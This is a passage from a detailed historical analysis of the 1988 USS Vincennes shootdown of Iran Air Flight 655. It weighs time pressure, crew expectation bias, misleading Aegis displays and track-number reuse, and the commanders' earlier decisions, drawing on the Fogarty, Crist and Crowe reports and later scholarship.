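Rogers was fighting Iranian boats at the same time. Boats had fired on his helicopter at about 0615Z, and Vincennes and Montgomery opened fire on two approaching groups at 0643Z, four minutes before the airliner took off. Vincennes fired 72 rounds before it ceased fire at 0703Z.

The boats were faster and more manoeuvrable than the cruiser, and they carried machine guns and rocket launchers. Rogers told the investigators that he most feared a massed high-speed attack in which the boats would rake the ship's upper works with gunfire and rockets. The damage was slight. An analysis after the fight found that shrapnel or spent bullets had struck the starboard bow.

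At 0650Z, at about the moment Rogers first heard of an F-14, a round stuck in the barrel of Vincennes' forward five-inch gun. The ship's only other five-inch gun, at the stern, could not point at the most dangerous boats unless the ship turned, so the tactical action officer put the rudder over by 30 degrees at 30 knots. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks and consoles in the combat information center (CIC), and the lights in the large displays flickered. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* (1988) reported that the ship heeled 32 degrees and that the officers could hear bullets pinging off the hull.

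Rogers had also been controlling Montgomery since 0620Z, and at 0651Z the officer in charge of the surface fight gave him control of Sides. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft was flying about 64 miles to the west and could have passed the cruiser's position to an attacker. Its crew had answered the cruiser's radio call at 0648Z, saying they were on a search mission and would stay clear. GW still counted its later turn towards Vincennes as a sign of an attack.

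Fogarty called the boats the "wolf closest to the sled", and Rogers treated them as the nearer threat. Crist found that the captain's display and selected track stayed on the boats. Rogers relied on spoken reports, mostly from GW, to follow the aircraft, so he probably gave it less than three minutes and 40 seconds of attention. When another officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

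### Crowe's case

Crowe made the strongest case for time pressure. He argued that Rogers needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and that nobody could have obtained it in under five minutes.

Crowe thought that reading the consoles correctly would not have supplied that proof, because an attacker could copy an airliner's code and route. Even if nobody had said "F-14", the aircraft would still have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also gave little weight to the false report that it was descending, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could attack whether it was climbing or not. The surest check was to have a pilot look at it, but no American aircraft was close enough.

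Crowe weighed this against what Rogers did know. The aircraft had taken off from a field that the Iranian air force used. It was flying straight toward the ship and not answering warnings, while Iranian boats were fighting the ship. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the boats until somebody proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came." He said at the Pentagon's news conference that the crew's mistakes "even cumulatively" did not decisively change the picture, according to the Los Angeles Times.

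If Crowe was right, almost any airliner that left Bandar Abbas during the gun battle, flew towards Vincennes and missed its radio calls would probably have been shot down, however well the ship's crew did its job. Crowe seems to have accepted something close to this. He argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight, and he called the flight crew's failure to monitor the international distress frequency "significantly negligent". Fogarty was more sympathetic to the pilot, who he thought was probably not listening because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers.

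But Rogers was weighing the evidence rather than requiring proof, so a correct altitude report might have influenced him. He had told the task force he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited when it reached that range because the ship had picked up none of the electronic emissions he expected from a fighter. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it.

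### A report that contradicted the screen

A shortage of time can explain why someone failed to look at an altitude reading, but it does not easily explain why someone reported the opposite of what the reading showed. As Flight 655 closed from 16 miles to 10, it climbed from 11,230 feet to 12,950, yet the tactical information coordinator (TIC), the petty officer who passed range and altitude to the command team, began announcing that it was descending.

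He had enough time himself. He had selected the track within its first minute, more than two minutes before Rogers heard of it. A rising altitude takes no longer to read than a falling one. He also had time to speak, since he testified that he used "every open spot" on the net to keep the officers informed. Crist concluded that he could not have been reading from his character readout (CRO), the small screen that showed the aircraft's altitude. GW also had a CRO directly in front of him, and Crist noted that a quick look would have settled the matter.

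Rogers also gained a minute and a quarter by waiting, but nobody in the CIC used it to correct the mistake. Fogarty praised him for the delay, which showed that he understood what was at stake. In the last part of the wait, however, Rogers heard the false report that the aircraft was descending, which he would not have heard had he fired at 20 miles. Another minute might have helped if someone had looked at the altitude, but it might equally have led to more false reports.

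The best reply is that time pressure works through stress. Fogarty's medical team advised him that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may all have played a major part. Crist also cited fatigue. People under severe strain tend to concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and stop checking the rest. This fits GW quite well, since he was talking to the task force by radio while advising the captain, and he told investigators that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

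The tapes contain some evidence of strain that does not depend on anyone's memory. In roughly the last minute before Rogers turned the key, the AAWC pressed the wrong button five times while the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after the key was turned. Until then he had also not completed the authorization for an illuminator, despite more than 20 requests from the missile operator and Rogers's order to light up the aircraft at 20 miles. Inexperience could also explain these errors, since Crist described the AAWC as an inexperienced officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training.

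Stress alone also doesn't predict the direction of an error. A distracted man might miss an altitude or give one that was out of date. Fogarty suggested that, in the excitement, the TIC might have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or swapped the two figures on his screen. Either mistake would produce a false descent.

The figures fit a confusion of range with altitude rather well. Range in miles falls by one for every mile an aircraft flies toward the ship, so anyone who mistook it for altitude in thousands of feet would hear a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gave for the TIC's reports. The TIC also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet and ten miles at missile launch, although its true altitude was almost 3,000 feet higher. These matches are suggestive, but three other men on watch supported his belief that the aircraft was descending, and nobody has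 recovered a recording of the words he used. Fogarty also gave the doctors' explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort new data to fit a story they already believe. On that view, time pressure made the error more likely, but the crew's existing beliefs determined which way they erred.

### Censure, medals and settlement

Fogarty's first recommendation was that nobody should face disciplinary or administrative action. Crist supported Rogers and disagreed only about GW, to whom he issued a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to "take timely and effective action" to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. Crist had estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide, yet by censuring GW he assumed that the man beside Rogers did have time to check.

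Crowe asked Carlucci to cancel the letter because he did not think GW's performance had been culpable. He also argued that such a letter is meant to teach an officer something privately, without harming his career, and that the publicity had made this impossible. This second reason would have applied even if GW had deserved the censure. Crowe did not think the checking had been good enough, however, and wrote in the same endorsement that GW or the AAWC should confirm important reports, such as descending altitude, especially when they arrive as the captain is about to fire.

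Carlucci had the letter withdrawn on 19 August, according to U.S. Department of Defense papers. The Los Angeles Times identified the officer as Lieutenant Commander Lustig and reported that President Reagan concurred in the findings. Nobody else was disciplined.

The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his two years in command of Vincennes and gave Lustig a commendation medal. Rogers's citation did not mention Flight 655.

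Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability, and agreed to pay $131.8 million, part of which covered unrelated Iranian claims. The families of the 248 Iranians who died were allotted $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

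## The second explanation: the crew saw what it expected

The second explanation is that much of the combat information center (CIC) in Vincennes believed the aircraft was an F-14 before anyone had looked closely at the evidence, and then interpreted the evidence to match. Stress and haste make mistakes more likely, but they don't explain why nearly all the mistakes on 3 July made the aircraft look more like an attacking fighter. The crew reported a military transponder code that Flight 655 never sent and a descent that never happened.

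### What primed the crew

Iran moved at least one F-14 from Bushehr to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and the task force told its ships the next day that the move was unprecedented. The U.S. Department of Defense listed an F-14 patrol from Bandar Abbas every day from then until 2 July. On three of the last four days, the patrol ran from 0700Z to 0900Z. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late at 0647Z, 13 minutes before the patrol had begun on those days, so anyone in CIC who had noticed the pattern could have expected an F-14 at about that time. American ships challenged no Iranian F-14s between 2 and 17 June but seven in the following two weeks, and USS Halsey warned one away on 2 July.

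The intelligence did not single out the F-14 as a threat to ships. The message of 26 June described it as a greater threat to allied aircraft. The June warnings about attacks on ships mostly concerned F-4s, which had made the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship, in February. Admiral Crowe later wrote that some reports had also mentioned refitted F-14s.

The holiday warning was vaguer still. Iraq had stepped up its air attacks on Iranian oil facilities, so the task force expected Iran to retaliate and told its ships to anticipate Revolutionary Guard attacks on shipping. Crowe wrote that there had also been a warning of some unusual assault over the 4 July weekend. He added that American and Muslim holidays inevitably produced such reports, so this one was probably worth less than it seemed. But when Iranian boats fired on Vincennes's helicopter on the morning of 3 July, the prediction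 must have seemed to be coming true.

When Flight 655 took off, Aegis was displaying only one aircraft as "assumed enemy", the Iranian P-3 patrol plane to the west, which could have guided an attacker to the ship.

Flight 655 soon received the similar label "unknown assumed enemy" under the standing order, and the C-130 transport received the same label just after the missiles were launched. The label did not permit anyone to fire, but it meant the crew would assume a contact from Iran was an enemy unless evidence showed it was harmless.

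Recent experience also encouraged the crew to expect a military aircraft. In the month to 2 July, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But ships chose which aircraft to challenge, and nearly 1,800 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in a single week that July. A captain who judged by his challenges would therefore badly overestimate the share of fighters.

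It is hard to prove that any of this influenced a particular man, but Golf Whiskey (GW), the captain's adviser on the air threat, admitted that it had influenced him. According to General Crist, GW named the holiday warning, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the P-3, the gun battle, and an earlier occasion when an Iranian F-14 had sent Mode II, code 1100.

### How one report spread

The identification supervisor (IDS) reported that code at about 0650Z, roughly three minutes after take-off. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. But several men, including GW, believed they had already heard of an F-14 from the ship's signals exploitation space, where specialists monitored Iranian transmissions. One other man remembered hearing that planes had scrambled, and another remembered a "possible F-4". The man on watch in that space denied reporting an F-14.

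Rear Admiral Fogarty thought the signals team had probably raised the first alert. His timeline puts what the men remembered at 0647Z, but his summary puts it at 0650Z. If the earlier time is right, some of the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 before there was any evidence for it. If the later time is right, the rumor and the Mode II report may have been the same event, remembered differently. Nobody recorded the ship's internal circuits, so the question will probably stay open.

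What followed is clearer. The IDS announced a "possible F-14" to all stations. The tactical information coordinator (TIC) interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he reported it over another circuit as an "Astro", the code word for an F-14. Another operator labeled its symbol "F-14" on the large screen display, and GW told the task force that an Iranian F-14 was inbound. All of this happened within about a minute. The crew had dropped the word "possible", and the large screen now showed the identification as if it were data.

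Four other men later said they had seen a Mode II reply themselves. One said he had read it on his character readout (CRO), which showed only replies matched to a track, but the tapes record no Mode II reply for this track. Some also remembered the Mode III code as 6675, the code the IDS gave, instead of the correct 6760. It is more likely that they heard the IDS and came to remember his reading as their own than that they misread their screens in the same way.

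After that, only one officer in the CIC is known to have suggested that the plane was an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody else there disputed the F-14 identification.

### Scenario fulfillment

The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist whom Fogarty had called in cautiously suggested that scenario fulfillment could apply. In scenario fulfillment, a person under strain becomes certain of a story, then unknowingly discards or misreads information that does not fit, so the story stays consistent. Crist quoted their statement that "the mind may reject incongruent data."

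They applied the idea mainly to the TIC. He had no doubt that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 heading for the ship and ignoring warnings. An attacking fighter would be expected to descend and speed up, and he reported both. The aircraft was in fact gaining a little speed, but it was still climbing.

His behavior on the circuit made the error worse, because the man most convinced of the threat became the main source of reports about it. He was afraid that the officers were "forgetting about the guy coming in" while they fought the boats, so he kept reminding them, and was reportedly yelling by the end. Fogarty, drawing on the medical advice, wrote that the TIC had taken on a leading role and thought the officer coordinating air defense was weak.

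GW may have made a similar error. He told Rogers that the aircraft had left its flight path to attack, and he later testified that it had appeared to veer towards the frigate Montgomery after Rogers ordered the ship to illuminate the aircraft with radar. The aircraft's recorded course stayed between 209 and 211 degrees from about the time of that order until the first missile hit.

The crew could also keep believing the aircraft was an F-14 when the facts were reported correctly. It emitted no fighter radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. It was in an airway, but an attacker might use one as cover. Both points were true, and together they left an airliner almost no way to show it was harmless, apart from answering the radio.

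### Why silence fitted the story

Flight 655 did not answer the ship's warnings, and Rogers counted that against it. Silence helps distinguish a fighter from an airliner only if an airliner would probably have replied, which depended here on the frequency and wording of the warnings.

Warships in the Gulf radioed aircraft on two distress frequencies, 243 MHz for military aircraft and 121.5 MHz for all aircraft. Fogarty's timeline lists nine warnings to Flight 655.

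| Time (Z) | Frequency | How the ship addressed the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0649 | Military | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" |
| 0650 | International | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 0651 | Military | "Iranian fighter" |
| 0651 | International | "Unidentified aircraft" |
| 0652 | Military | "Iran aircraft fighter" |
| 0652 | International | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 0652 | Military | "Iranian F-14" |
| 0653 | International (from USS Sides) | By its position and transponder code |
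| 0654 | Military | By its course and speed |

Three of the nine warnings called the aircraft a fighter, all of them on the military frequency. The operator on that frequency went from "unidentified" to "F-14" in about three minutes, which shows how quickly the identification became fixed. The airliner's pilots never heard these warnings, so the wording could not have misled them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sent five experts to investigate, and UPI (1988) reported their published summary. They counted 11 radio challenges. Seven were on 243 MHz, which the airliner had no equipment to receive. It could have received the other four, three from Vincennes and one from Sides, on 121.5 MHz, which Iran Air had told its crews to monitor at all times over the Gulf. The experts concluded that the pilots may not have been listening early in the flight, or may not have realized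 that the ships were calling them. ICAO (1989) recorded that the airliner's crew were properly qualified and that nothing suggested physical or psychological trouble.

The pilots quite plausibly did not recognize that the calls were meant for them. Vincennes gave a course, a speed and usually an altitude, which could have described other aircraft nearby. The speed was ground speed from radar, while the pilots' main speed instrument showed airspeed, which is normally different. A call from Sides included the transponder code, which the pilots could have checked against their own setting, but by then the aircraft was about 15 miles from Vincennes, and Rogers turned the firing key well under a minute later.

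The task force's briefing for newly arrived ships had said that on 243 MHz "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Silence on that frequency therefore could not help the crew tell a fighter from an airliner. Silence on 121.5 MHz was better evidence, since a British Airways flight had answered a challenge from an American frigate on 8 June and the P-3 had answered Vincennes on the morning of the shootdown. But Vincennes made just three calls on that frequency and Sides made one, and none addressed Flight 655 by name. GW and Rogers seem to have treated the silence on both frequencies as one continuous refusal to answer.

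Iran asked ICAO's Council to condemn the United States, according to *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). In March 1989 the Council instead deplored the airliner's accidental destruction as a consequence of "errors in identification of the aircraft". It did not settle why the crew made those errors.

### The psychologists' testimony

Five psychologists testified for the American Psychological Association before a panel of the House Armed Services Committee on 6 October 1988. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) lists them as Fischhoff, Helmreich, Nisbett, Pew and Slovic. The association said in its summary that predictable failings of judgment under stress, compounded by complex technology, had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown.

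Richard Nisbett told the committee that under stress "people may treat other people's judgments as fact" (Squires, 1988, *Peril for Pilots*). This point fits the evidence best and is close to what happened to the word "possible". Nisbett thought that training could reduce such errors. Robert Helmreich, who studied aircrews, said that the crew should have double-checked, and that a team aware of its own stress is more likely to do so.

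The Vincennes crew believed each other over the computer, which had the right code and altitude. GW, who had admitted reacting to people he trusted, also told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything" to him. Richard Pew warned that operators may trust a computer's recommendation more than it deserves, but that is a weak explanation of what happened on Vincennes.

Roberts, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected that the psychologists had relied on Fogarty's report and its endorsements. Fogarty had written only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". The psychologists treated that guess as a finding, and Congress then paid for a research program on decisions under stress, whose studies cited Vincennes as an example. Her criticism is fair. The psychologists knew the research on judgment but had no new evidence about this crew, so their testimony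 should not count as a second, independent diagnosis.

### The case against bias

Rogers never accepted that his men had imagined the descent. In his memoir, which Roberts quotes, he describes asking a Navy medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something the recorded data did not support. In its draft report, the team called it "highly implausible" that so many men, several of them experienced, would share the same distortion. Roberts took this to be the team that had advised Fogarty. If so, this was a later visit, because the team left on 7 August, after Fogarty signed his report on 28 July. The team's stated conclusion was that the crew was psychologically fit for operations, which does not address what went wrong on 3 July.

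The team's argument depends on whether the five men judged separately. If each man had a one in ten chance of wrongly seeing a descent, the chance that all five did so independently would be one in 100,000. If four of them simply took their view from the fifth, the chance that all five were wrong would be one in ten. The TIC was announcing a descent on a circuit that many of the crew shared, and Crowe doubted that the men who supported the TIC's account had reached it independently.

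Their later testimony was even less independent. By 1630Z on the day of the shootdown, Vincennes had reported by message that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. Several witnesses gave investigators one or both of those figures. The readings from before the launch never put Flight 655 above 385 knots. The men may have misread their screens in the same way, but they also had days to talk before the hearings opened on 13 July.

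In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, rejected the diagnosis of bias and argued that the crew reasoned sensibly from wrong data. The record gives him considerable support on the F-14 identification. The IDS checked the commercial schedule as soon as the aircraft appeared, and the schedule had Flight 655 leaving 27 minutes earlier. The TIC interrogated the aircraft a second time. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II, so a genuine Mode II reply from this aircraft would almost have ruled out an Airbus. Anyone who believed the reply came from this aircraft was right to call it military.

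Those who blame expectation can answer that sensible people revise their view when a reading cannot be repeated. The TIC's second interrogation and the ship's automatic ones returned only Mode III, yet the crew's confidence rose. Klein's side can reply that a missing Mode II was weak evidence that the aircraft was harmless, because a pilot can switch a transponder mode off and the Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April had sent no replies at all. Most of the men had also heard only the first report and had no reason to know that the second attempt had failed.

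The altitude is harder for Klein to explain. The IDS did have a Mode II reply on his readout, and his mistake was to attach it to Flight 655. No comparable error is known for the reported descent, since Aegis held the correct altitude throughout and could display it on any console where an operator selected the right track. If the TIC had the right track selected, his data were correct and his report was wrong, which is what scenario fulfillment predicts. Klein's explanation therefore requires that a false altitude somehow reached the consoles. Roberts describes a theory in which the track numbers of the airliner and a descending American A-6 attack aircraft were confused, so the crew was reading the A-6's altitude.

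## The third explanation: displays and controls that misled

Nobody disputes that Aegis measured Flight 655 correctly. The consoles took its altitude from the airliner's transponder for about the first three minutes and from the ship's radar after that, and both sources showed it climbing until the missiles reached it. The case against the equipment is that its altitude display, identification readout, drawing of the airway and numbering of tracks made this information hard to find and some wrong information easy to pick up. The anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) also had trouble with his weapon-selection buttons, but his mistakes could at most have delayed the launch.

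### A climb shown as a single number

The large screen displays (LSDs) could show the crew's opinion that the aircraft was an "F-14", but not its current altitude, a measurement that counted against that opinion. An operator had to read the altitude from the character readout (CRO). According to the U.S. Department of Defense, this small screen also listed the track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, bearing, range, identification replies and tracking quality.

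The listed contents of the CRO do not include rate of climb, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude, remember it and compare it with a later reading. Flight 655 was climbing at about 1,700 feet a minute, so two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by less than 300 feet. An operator who was talking on one circuit and listening to another could easily forget the first reading.

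The crew then had to report the altitude to Captain Rogers by voice over the crowded net 15. That net worked so badly during the engagement that they had to switch between it and net 16, and Rear Admiral Fogarty asked the Navy to find out why.

This helps explain why Rogers never noticed the climb. But it poorly explains the reports of a descent, because someone who had forgotten the previous altitude should be as likely to guess "climbing" as "descending".

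### An identification readout that stayed at the airfield

The false Mode II reply has a better mechanical explanation. The range gate, the range interval an operator set on the remote control indicator (RCI), did not follow a selected track. If the aircraft moved, the operator had to move the gate by hand.

The identification supervisor (IDS) selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew six or seven miles towards the ship, and its symbol moved with it, but the gate stayed near the airfield. The IDS was therefore watching one aircraft on his main screen while his RCI could show replies from any other aircraft at Bandar Abbas.

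A reply from the ground at the airfield would not ordinarily have reached Vincennes. By the horizon formula for sea-skimming missiles, a transponder 16 feet above the surface is out of range beyond about 14 miles, and the airfield was 47 miles away. But analysts at the Joint Electronic Warfare Center in San Antonio concluded that the atmospheric duct that extended the radar's range that morning reached up to about 485 feet and also extended the range of the identification equipment. Fogarty thought a C-130, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground could have replied.

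A fault in the ship's identification antenna may have contributed. When technicians checked it later in July, one of its 16 phase shifters, the parts that steer the beam, had no output and another was slightly weak. They did not consider this significant, but it could have let the antenna occasionally pick up a reply from a direction it was not pointing in.

This account explains why the reply appeared on the RCI but never in the ship's automatic interrogations, which matched every reply to a track, but it still has gaps. Nobody identified the aircraft that answered, and General Crist only called the idea plausible. The IDS remembered seeing the reply when the airliner was at 9,000 feet, but the tapes show it at that altitude just before 0652Z, about two minutes after he reported the reply. Another operator remembered a single Mode II reply on his own RCI when the aircraft was 20 miles away.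 If he was right, a second operator's gate was also in the wrong place.

Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to lock the gate to the selected track. He also wanted better training in the RCI's different modes, so he evidently thought the way operators used it was partly at fault.

### An airway without width

The LSD in front of Golf Whiskey (GW), the captain's adviser on the air threat, showed the airway Amber 59 as a single line, without its edges. The airway extended ten miles to each side of that line, and Flight 655 was 3.4 miles west of it when the missiles hit. On a 42-inch panel set to a 64-mile scale, 3.4 miles is an inch or two, so GW could see that the aircraft was off the line but not that it was inside the airway.

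Rogers counted this against the aircraft. He had seen airliners keep exactly to the centreline, and he thought three or four miles was unusual.

The crew had also drawn the line slightly west of the true centre. The airliner was west of centre too, so this error made it look closer to the line than it was. The harm came from not showing the corridor's width, and the equipment is hardly to blame for that. Operators could draw line segments, circles and ellipses on the LSDs, so they could have marked the edges with two more lines.

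A better drawing of the airway would have removed one thing that Rogers and GW took as evidence of an attack, but it could not have proved the aircraft harmless. Admiral Crowe called the airway a peripheral point.

### One track number, two aircraft

The track-number theory is Rogers's own. He explained it to students at the Naval Postgraduate School in 1990 and in interviews for Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), which Roberts supervised.

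Each ship on a data link draws its track numbers from its own block, and Vincennes had 4400 to 4576. By Rogers's account, USS Sides used numbers from outside its block, reporting Flight 655 first as 4130 and then as 4131 after dropping off the link and rejoining. When Vincennes's computers replaced 4474, the ship's own number for the flight, with 4131, they released the old number for reuse. The system did not alert the operators to the change. The track also had an internal storage number that stayed the same from detection to impact, but the operators could not see it.

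Rogers believes that 4474 then reappeared on a different aircraft. An American A-6 on patrol over the Gulf of Oman was descending and speeding up, and the destroyer USS Spruance had by chance numbered it 4474. The British warship HMS Manchester passed the track to Vincennes when it joined the link. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of moving his cursor to the airliner's symbol, and the answer was that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

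The tapes confirm a good deal of this. Manchester joined the link at 0651Z and sent TN 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. At 0652Z an operator in Vincennes selected that track for five seconds, and 40 seconds later it dropped out of the system. This is what his console held, beside the figures for the airliner as it reached 20 miles:

| | Flight 655 (TN 4131) | The other aircraft (TN 4474) |
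|---|---|---|
| Range in nautical miles | 20 | 110 |
| Bearing from Vincennes | 21 degrees | 139 degrees |
| Altitude in feet | 10,000 | 11,900 |
| Speed in knots | 360 | 448 |
| Identity | Unknown assumed enemy | Friendly strike aircraft |

Fogarty wrote that a track crossover "did not occur", reasoning that no two aircraft on the link had carried the number 4131 at once. That is true, but it does not answer Rogers's theory, which concerns 4474, a number that two aircraft carried at different times. Fogarty's own timeline recorded the reuse.

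The best evidence for the theory is the reported speed. The IDS and the ship's message later that day both put the aircraft at 445 knots, and the man who gave the warnings on the international distress frequency remembered 450. Flight 655 never reached those speeds before launch, but TN 4474 was doing 448, and it is hard to see where else the figure came from. Men who were only imagining an attacking F-14 might have reported the 500 to 550 knots that Iranian F-14s reached on interceptions.

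The theory is much worse at explaining the reported descent. The published entry for TN 4474 gives a single altitude, and only Rogers's account has the aircraft descending. The track had left the system by about 0653:45Z at the latest. Fogarty found that the first wrong altitude went out on the captain's circuit at about that time, and that the reports to Rogers had been correct until then.

The tactical information coordinator (TIC), who made most of the reports of a descent, was probably not misled by the mix-up. He remembered the airliner's track number changing to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away. He also testified that he reported the falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and at nine. If he had been reading the data for TN 4474, he would have seen a range of 110 miles.

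Dotterway used statistics to try to settle the matter. She compared 18 altitudes that crew members remembered with the system's readings. The differences ranged from zero to 7,000 feet and tended to grow as the aircraft came closer. She also calculated the correlation between altitude and range in the system's data, where −1 means that the aircraft climbed by the same amount for each mile it came closer. The correlation was −0.997 for Flight 655 alone and −0.293 with the reading for TN 4474 included. She concluded that two aircraft were involved and that the data supported Rogers.

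Her calculation shows that TN 4474 was a different aircraft, which the tapes had already established by placing it 110 miles away. It does not show that anyone confused the two aircraft. The errors were largest around missile launch, after TN 4474 had gone. The 18 memories came from 12 watch positions, one of which had no altitude readout.

The mistaken selection was real, and the man who made it could probably have told investigators what happened next. Dotterway noted that Fogarty's report contains no recollection from that man, so nobody knows whether he said anything aloud. The investigators also could not determine which tracks Rogers, GW and the tactical action officer had selected, and one of them might have called up TN 4474 as well. The mix-up most likely gave the crew a false speed but had little to do with the false descent.

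### Two ways to get a false descent from true data

Fogarty offered two other explanations for the reported descent, neither of which requires a second aircraft. One is that the TIC confused range with altitude. The tapes make this more convincing because they show Flight 655 at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, so its range in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were nearly the same number. An operator who switched from one to the other at that point would not have noticed a jump. He would have read 12, then 11, 10 and 9. The first falling altitude the TIC remembered was the one he gave at 11 miles.

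Fogarty's other explanation is faulty memory. The ship's air controller supervisor said he had noted an altitude of 7,800 feet and a range of six miles on his console when the missiles hit, but the airliner was then at 13,500 feet and eight miles. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had read the altitude correctly but remembered the reading as about half a minute earlier than it was, because the falling wreckage passed 7,800 feet 33 seconds after impact. The tapes support this, since they record the wreckage at 8,300 feet 31 seconds after impact.

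This may also be the source of the 7,800-foot figure in the ship's message and in other men's testimony, but it cannot explain anything Rogers heard before he fired.

Other witnesses put the descent much earlier than the TIC did. The operator who gave the warnings on the military frequency remembered the aircraft reaching 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then descending before it reached 20 miles. This seems to support the track-number theory, because someone who saw 11,900 feet for TN 4474 and then the airliner's true altitude of 9,000 or 10,000 feet would have thought the aircraft was descending.

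But the recordings contradict him. The warning broadcast on his frequency during that same minute gave the altitude as 9,000 feet, which was correct. He also remembered quoting speeds about 100 knots lower than those on the international frequency, but the two sets of recorded warnings differ by 13 knots at most. His memory was unreliable on a point where his console had plainly shown him the right figure.

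The timing of the TIC's reports casts doubt on whether they decided the matter. If he was right that he first reported falling altitude at 11 miles, the report came too late to influence the decision, because Flight 655 came within 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. Fogarty's team put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. That is more likely, because Rogers listed falling altitude among his reasons for firing and GW remembered a continuous run of such reports.

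### The changes they asked for, and the defence of the displays

Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the LSDs so that crews could choose to show altitude on them. Crowe also asked the Navy to examine a way of showing "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact, which would have saved operators from comparing successive altitude readings.

Crowe and Defense Secretary Carlucci had seen a mock-up of the Aegis consoles at Wallops Island, Virginia, where the staff partly reconstructed the shootdown. Crowe wrote that to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the large screen displays, so that Rogers and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between screens.

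These were requests for study, which Carlucci passed to the Secretary of the Navy on 19 August 1988. The investigation's papers therefore predate any change to the ships, so they don't show which ideas the Navy adopted. Experiments with new displays came later.

Crowe's view is close to that of human-factors specialists, who study how equipment fits the people using it. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman has long argued that much of what investigators call human error begins with equipment that takes no account of how people see and remember. On that view, it is more useful to ask why the captain depended on a petty officer to learn that the plane was climbing than to ask why the petty officer misread a number.

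The best defence of the displays is that, as Crist noted, the CROs showed the correct altitude all along. The U.S. Department of Defense report supports this. The man on the international frequency broadcast an altitude of 10,000 feet when the aircraft was 20 miles away, which matched the figure in the system. Another man on watch remembered about 10,300 feet at 22 miles and never saw the aircraft descend. The computers in Vincennes also sent the aircraft's rising altitude to other ships over the data link, as 10,500 feet, then 12,500 and then 13,000. The task force commander's flagship, Coronado, could normally receive such data, but its link was not working.

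This answers the claim that the CRO misled the TIC. It is a weaker answer to Crowe, who complained about what Rogers could see. GW might have checked his own CRO, but only if he already doubted the report. If the LSD had shown "ascending", Rogers and GW could have seen, without touching a console, that it contradicted a shouted report of a descent. It is less certain that they would have believed the screen, since the crew had already found ways to fit other correct facts to an F-14.

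## The fourth explanation: decisions by commanders before the aircraft took off

The fourth explanation is that Captain Rogers and his superiors created the conditions for the mistake before Flight 655 took off, when they let Vincennes, an air-defence cruiser, chase small boats up to the Iranian coast. By the time the airliner took off, the ship was in a gun battle that took up most of Rogers's attention. He had also changed his watch team in a way that removed a check that might have caught the error.

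Commander David Carlson, who captained the frigate USS Sides that day, made the case against Rogers in *Proceedings* in September 1989. John Barry and Roger Charles took it much further in "Sea of Lies", Newsweek's cover story of 13 July 1992. David Evans returned to it in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* (1993), for which he interviewed Carlson and Rogers and watched a videotape that Navy journalists shot on the cruiser's bridge.

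### "Robo Cruiser"

Carlson wrote that officers in the Gulf had nicknamed Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. He guessed that the crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do.

The nickname came from an encounter on 2 June, the second day of the cruiser's first Gulf patrol. The Iranian frigate Alborz had stopped a bulk carrier and sent a party to search it for war material bound for Iraq, as international law allowed. Vincennes took control of Sides and ordered it to take position about 1,500 yards behind the Iranian ship. Captain Robert Hattan, whom Carlson was about to relieve, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. The task force agreed with Hattan, released Sides from Rogers's control and told the cruiser to back off and observe.

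Rogers gave a different version in his memoir, *Storm Center* (1992). He dated the encounter to 14 June and wrote that "no one wanted to escalate the problem." He later told Evans that 2 June was correct. Hattan, another captain, confirmed Carlson's account. Fogarty's investigators left the incident out of their report.

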